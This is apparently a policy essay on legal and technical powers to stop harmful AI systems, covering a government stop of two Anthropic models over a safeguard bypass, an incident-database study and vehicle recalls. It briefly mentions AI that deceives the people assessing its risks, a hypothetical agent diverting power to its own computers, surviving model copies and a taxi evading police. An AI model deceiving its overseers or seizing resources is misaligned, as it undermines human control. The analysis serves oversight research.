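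Independent evidence will matter more as AI does more of developers' research. Perez quotes a warning in Anthropic's safety policy that AI systems might one day produce much of the analysis behind risk assessments while also being good at deception. An official who relied only on that analysis might be deciding whether to shut down a system using evidence the system itself had produced.

### Appeals against a stop

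Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, but the request would not delay the order. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order.

Keeping the order in force during an appeal makes sense, because otherwise almost any company could postpone a shutdown by appealing. But the official who issued the order would be the first to reconsider it, and the bill sets no deadline for the court. Only the company that received the order may petition, so a hospital that had lost access to the model would depend on the developer to appeal.

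UA.News reports that under California's proposal an order would also take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court for a temporary injunction. This would protect better against a politically motivated order if a judge could hear the developer within a day or two. A judge may struggle to assess the technical evidence that quickly, so the state would need to provide its reasons and test results with the order.

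### Returning to service

Few AI laws say how a stop should end, though this may matter most to a company whose main product has been shut down. The AI Kill Switch Act sets no expiry date and no conditions for restarting. California's experts propose requiring the state to lift an order once the imminent danger has passed. The state's emergency services office would then investigate what happened.

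Aviation offers a more exact model. In March 2019, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded every Boeing 737 MAX in the United States after flight-control software contributed to two fatal crashes. It acted on preliminary evidence, and it grounded the whole type because the fault was in the design.

The agency lifted the order 20 months later, in November 2020, but each aircraft needed work before it could carry passengers again. Airlines had to install new flight-control software, reroute some wiring, test the sensors that had triggered the faulty system, and complete a flight without passengers. Pilots also needed new training. These requirements were specific enough that airlines knew exactly what to do and inspectors could check that it had been done.

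Anthropic's models returned much faster. The company trained a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block the bypass the government had pointed to. The government checked the fix and restored access in stages. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

| | Boeing 737 MAX | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the stop | Two fatal crashes | A demonstrated way around Fable's safeguards |
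| Who stopped operating | Airlines, on the aviation regulator's order | Anthropic, after an export-control order |
| Conditions for return | Published repairs, tests and pilot training | A classifier that blocked the known bypass |
| Time until return began or finished | 20 months until the order ended | 19 days until worldwide return |

The speed was reasonable because nobody had shown any harm and 20 months is a very long time in AI. But the repair was also narrower. A mechanic can confirm that an aircraft has the new software and wiring, but blocking one bypass is little evidence that others are blocked. A better test would have given independent experts a fixed period to look for other bypasses of the same kind, and allowed operation to resume only if they found no more than a number agreed in advance.

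The order barring Waymo from freeways falls between these cases because it specifies which situations the company's cars must handle but not how well they must handle them. Any order to stop an AI system should specify the fault, the test for the repair and who decides whether the system has passed. If officials don't yet know the fault, they can set a short deadline for finding it.

### Abuse, disruption and false assurance

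Opponents of emergency shutdown powers can point to the June directive as evidence of how officials might abuse them. The government interrupted two products without publishing its reasons. A future administration could threaten a company that had criticised it, or keep a model offline for a few months to help a competitor. State powers carry similar risks. A developer that can't separate its Californian users from everyone else might also have to apply a state order worldwide.

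But the June case is at least as good an argument for a proper law. The government stopped both models without any power designed for the purpose, so the lack of one did not protect Anthropic, and no AI law set a standard of evidence, a deadline or a way to resume operation. OpenAI also delayed GPT-5.6 that month, under protest, at the government's request. That delay was based on voluntary agreements, so there was no order to appeal.

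Perez suggests limits that would make abuse harder. An emergency order should identify the activity to stop, give reasons, and expire after a short period unless officials show that it is still necessary. It should also set the conditions for resuming and specify who can certify that the company has met them. The AI Kill Switch Act lacks most of these limits, and Congress could add them in a page of text.

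Disruption is harder to avoid, because a halt also affects customers who have done nothing wrong. If a hospital, a bank and a water company all depend on one model, an order to stop it could cause some of the harm it was meant to prevent. Perez would require such organisations to be able to provide a minimum service without AI, enough for a hospital to decide which patients to treat first or for a bank to authorise payments. The agency that gives the order should also be able to work without the systems it may shut down.

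A shutdown law could also make people too confident. It would not reach downloaded models and would do little about harms that nobody reports. In Perez's study of AI incidents, most harms ran their course without a stop. Stand-down drills could reveal some of these weaknesses if they included cloud companies and major customers. California's experts want developers of large systems to demonstrate that they can shut down their models, a better requirement than a written assurance.

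## How digital and physical enforcement differ

An official who wants to stop a harmful system needs both the authority to order a stop and a working way to carry it out. Perez studied about 1,400 incidents to find out which is usually missing. The answer seems to differ between digital and physical harms, although the evidence is weaker than it appears from the main figures.

### What stopped harmful systems

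The incidents come from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI systems that caused or nearly caused harm. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently reviewed the reports on 1,400 incidents and recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system (if anything did), and whether a stop was feasible. Perez settled their disagreements, partly by personal judgement and partly by rules chosen in advance. The analysis excluded 187 incidents in which AI played only an incidental part, leaving 1,213.

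Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these, or 80%. In most of the other 241, an institution stepped in.

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A company's own decision | 76 | 32% |
| An order from a government agency | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 | 14% |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 | 13% |

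In 2016 Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day of its launch, after it began producing racist posts. In 2022 a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in São Paulo's metro.

The study does not count a withdrawal as a stop if it comes after the harm is complete, but this rule is hard to apply consistently. The study counts Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, after one of its cars killed a pedestrian, but excludes a Californian shopping mall's decision to dock its security robots days after one ran into a small child.

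The 80% also doesn't measure how often attempts to stop AI fail. A runtime gate that blocks a bad payment will rarely produce an incident report, so the database must contain mostly cases in which nobody intervened in time.

### Missing authority or missing technology

In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody could have stopped the system but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but something needed for it was missing. Perez calls this a legal gap when the technical means existed but nobody had the authority to use them or make someone else use them. For instance, no institution had the job of suspending COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, and American courts kept using it after researchers had documented its errors and racial bias.

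An enforcement gap is technical when the means to close it have not yet been built. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white lorry that its cameras had not distinguished from the bright sky, and the driver died. No system then available could have detected the danger in time.

Legal authority was missing in 506 of the 632 cases and technology in 126. The balance was very different for physical harm.

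| Type of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing | Legal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

If these figures are right, digital harms mostly call for new legal powers and physical harms mostly call for better brakes and sensors.

### How well the finding holds up

The two coders, Claude and Codex, agreed in only 60% of incidents on whether a stop was feasible. Their agreement score was 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They often disagreed about companies that could have switched off their own systems but had no legal duty to do so. One coder might count the stop as available while the other counted it as missing because nobody could compel it.

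This disagreement doesn't explain the main result. Where both models independently found a gap, 83% of the gaps were still legal ones. But the models could also make the same mistake. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which they agreed, chosen mostly because they were difficult or serious, and changed the coding of five.

Deepfakes are a bigger problem because there are two reasonable views of what is missing. The coding instructions classed harm from AI-generated content spread through platforms as a legal gap, on the grounds that the main thing missing was a duty to remove it. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, passed by the US Congress in 2025, now requires platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. But a reader could equally say that the missing element is a filter that reliably catches such images before anyone sees them.

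Perez tested the convention by reversing the 78 cases in which it had settled a disagreement. Coding them as technical cuts the overall legal share from 80% to 68%. This test is too mild, because the models also applied the convention themselves. Claude cited it in its explanations for 331 of the 506 legal cases and Codex for 322, including 249 cases where both did. Excluding the 404 cases where at least one model cited it leaves 102 legal gaps and 126 technical ones.

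These counts come from a keyword search, and many of the 404 cases might count as legal gaps under any sensible definition. Still, the claim that law is usually the missing element depends heavily on deepfakes and similar content.

The result for physical harm is more robust, though the category unexpectedly includes chatbots. Chatbots and similar systems accounted for 18 of the 51 technical gaps, mostly in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice. Fifteen gaps involved vehicles and nine involved robots. Without the chatbot cases, there would still be 33 technical gaps and at most 13 legal ones.

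The study has much less data on autonomous agents, which account for 120 of its 1,213 incidents. Two-thirds of those 120 involved physical harm. Among the agents that nobody stopped, Perez found five legal gaps and 30 technical ones. Only six of the technical gaps involved software agents.

The harm was physical in 24 of these 35 cases, of which 22 had technical gaps and two had legal ones. Of the 11 non-physical cases, eight had technical gaps and three had legal ones. Technology may therefore be the more common gap for autonomous agents in general, including digital ones. Eleven cases are far too few to be sure, but they don't support the idea that a rogue purchasing agent is mainly a legal problem.

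The autonomous agents were stopped more often (32%) than systems with no such autonomy (18%). This may be because institutions are more cautious about autonomous machines or because the machines are more dangerous, and the data are not enough to tell which. Resistance was very rare. Perez found only two cases, including a Cruise taxi that drove away from a police officer who had pulled it over in San Francisco in 2022.

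### The two settings compared

With so few software agents in the incident record, a comparison has to rest mostly on how each kind of system works.

| | Software agent | Vehicle, drone or robot |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Can delete a database in seconds | Can injure someone in seconds, and needs time and distance to stop |
| Copying | Anyone with a saved copy can restart it | Nobody can quickly copy the body, but one program may steer a whole fleet |
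| Location | Its model, program and memory may be on different companies' servers | In one place, usually in plain sight |
| Identification | Often has no reliable identifier | A number plate or broadcast usually leads to an owner |
| Reversibility | Backups and refunds can undo some harm, but not a leak | Nobody can undo a serious injury |
| Danger caused by stopping | Usually low, unless something essential depends on it | Often high while it is moving |
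| Borders | The operator, servers and victims may be in different countries | Local law applies where it stands, though its software may come from abroad |
| Who holds the means | Several companies, each of which controls one part | The operator, and often someone standing nearby |

The biggest difference is that software can be copied and stored in many places. Police who tow a taxi know they have it, but an outsider can't easily confirm that no copy of a deleted model survives. So when the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo company Everalbum in 2021 to delete face-recognition models it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent, the order relied on the company's own sworn statement. An order to delete a rogue agent would have the same weakness.

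Stopping a software agent also takes more coordination than stopping a physical one. California highway patrol officers could block a Waymo with their own cars without asking the company for anything. Containing the Conficker computer worm, which began spreading in 2008, took voluntary cooperation among antivirus firms, internet service providers and the organisations that manage website names. Perez quotes a participant as saying the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do" because members would have quit.

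Borders also make digital enforcement harder. Canada's Supreme Court has upheld an order requiring Google to remove search results worldwide, while the EU's highest court declined to require worldwide removal in a privacy case. An agent's operator could avoid an order by renting a server in a country whose courts won't enforce it. It is much harder for a taxi company to move a car out of the local police's jurisdiction.

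Software has two advantages for enforcers. Pausing it is usually safe, so a company can justify a pause on weaker evidence than it would need to halt a taxi on a motorway. People can also make digital actions reversible. Perez proposes legally required delays for certain risky actions, such as holding a transfer before it settles or keeping deleted files recoverable. These delays give someone time to intervene, whereas a physical event such as a collision can't be held for review.

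Perez would make exceptions to such delays where waiting is dangerous. A hospital, for example, can't wait an hour for an agent's urgent message to reach a doctor.

### Four kinds of stop

The table makes the two settings look more separate than they are. Perez instead distinguishes four kinds of stop by what it takes to carry them out:

- A **simple stop** needs one action, such as pressing the button on an escalator.
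- A **sequenced stop** has to follow a safe order. Abruptly halting a chemical plant can release heat, pressure or toxic gas, so trained operators shut it down in stages.
- A **networked stop** affects other machines. When a train stops on a line, someone has to hold back the trains behind it.
- A **distributed stop** needs several parties to act, because each controls only part of the system. The system may also work around a partial stop.

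Even a simple stop button can fail because nobody presses it. In February 2026 an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, caught a man's clothing. For more than twenty minutes riders passed him without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman that July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

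When a shutdown has to follow a sequence, a company must decide who may start it. After a refinery fire in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown over a safety hazard and the qualified operator in charge order one. This is a good model for companies that run agents, because a junior accountant may be the first to notice strange payments but may not know which tasks are safe to interrupt.

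On some railways, a crew can quickly stop approaching trains by clipping a wire across both rails, which makes the signalling system register the track as occupied and set the signals protecting it to stop. This works because the same signals control every train on the line, whereas agents from different companies have no shared signal of this kind.

Perez places agentic AI in the distributed category. That fits an agent whose model, tools and memory belong to different companies, but it seems too broad for a small agent that runs entirely on one laptop, where closing the program is a simple stop. A trading agent that has made only the first of two linked trades needs a sequenced stop, even though nothing about it is physical. A fleet of driverless taxis needs a networked stop, because cars that halt in the wrong place block other taxis and fire engines.

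Digital agents can also cause physical emergencies. Perez imagines an agent that manages a country's energy supply and diverts power from desalination plants to its own computers. Switching off the agent might take seconds, but the plants would need days to recover, and people would need drinking water in the meantime.

Physical measures can also work on digital agents. Cutting the power to an agent's server stops it as effectively as a clamp stops a car, provided the agent has no copies elsewhere.

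### Repairing two million cars by software

Tesla's 2023 recall of cars with Autosteer is the clearest example of digital and physical enforcement overlapping. It shows how a regulator can use software to restrict a physical machine without taking it off the road. These cars are less autonomous than a driverless taxi, though, because the driver remains responsible while Autosteer is on.

In August 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration began investigating crashes in which Teslas using Autosteer hit stationary emergency vehicles. It eventually identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) records that the company disagreed with the agency's analysis but agreed to recall 2,031,220 cars.

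Tesla began sending the update on or around 12 December 2023. It added checks on whether drivers were paying attention and made some alerts more prominent. It also began suspending drivers from Autopilot for one week after three or five forced disengagements, depending on whether the car had a working cabin camera. By January 2026, 98.8% of the cars had received the remedy, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

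Delivering the update took little time compared with the 28-month investigation that preceded it. Faster delivery would therefore have made little difference to drivers who crashed during the investigation.

Installing the update also did not guarantee that it worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) announced a new investigation in April 2024, after the agency identified 20 crashes involving updated cars. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) reports that when testers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference between old and updated cars in when the warnings began. It also reports that one part of the remedy, which made it more obvious to drivers that Autosteer had switched off, was optional on cars already sold. Drivers could turn that change off again, even while driving.

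Twenty crashes among two million cars don't prove that the update failed. To judge that, the agency would need to know how far people drove with Autosteer before and after the update, and it asked Tesla for those figures. But a safety restriction that drivers can switch off is poorly suited to preventing careless driving.

Software updates can sometimes also address hardware faults. In 2025 Tesla recalled about 376,000 cars whose power steering could fail because of electrical stress on a circuit board, and released an update designed to prevent the damage. The US safety agency later closed its investigation, according to The Straits Times' *US safety agency ends power steering probe into 376,000 Tesla EVs*. Cars whose circuit boards had already failed would presumably still need physical repair.

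Regulators should test a software remedy on the road before treating the problem as solved. In November 2026, CBT News reported that NHTSA was examining a fix that Waymo had made to 2,895 vehicles after violations involving school buses. Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing the fix.
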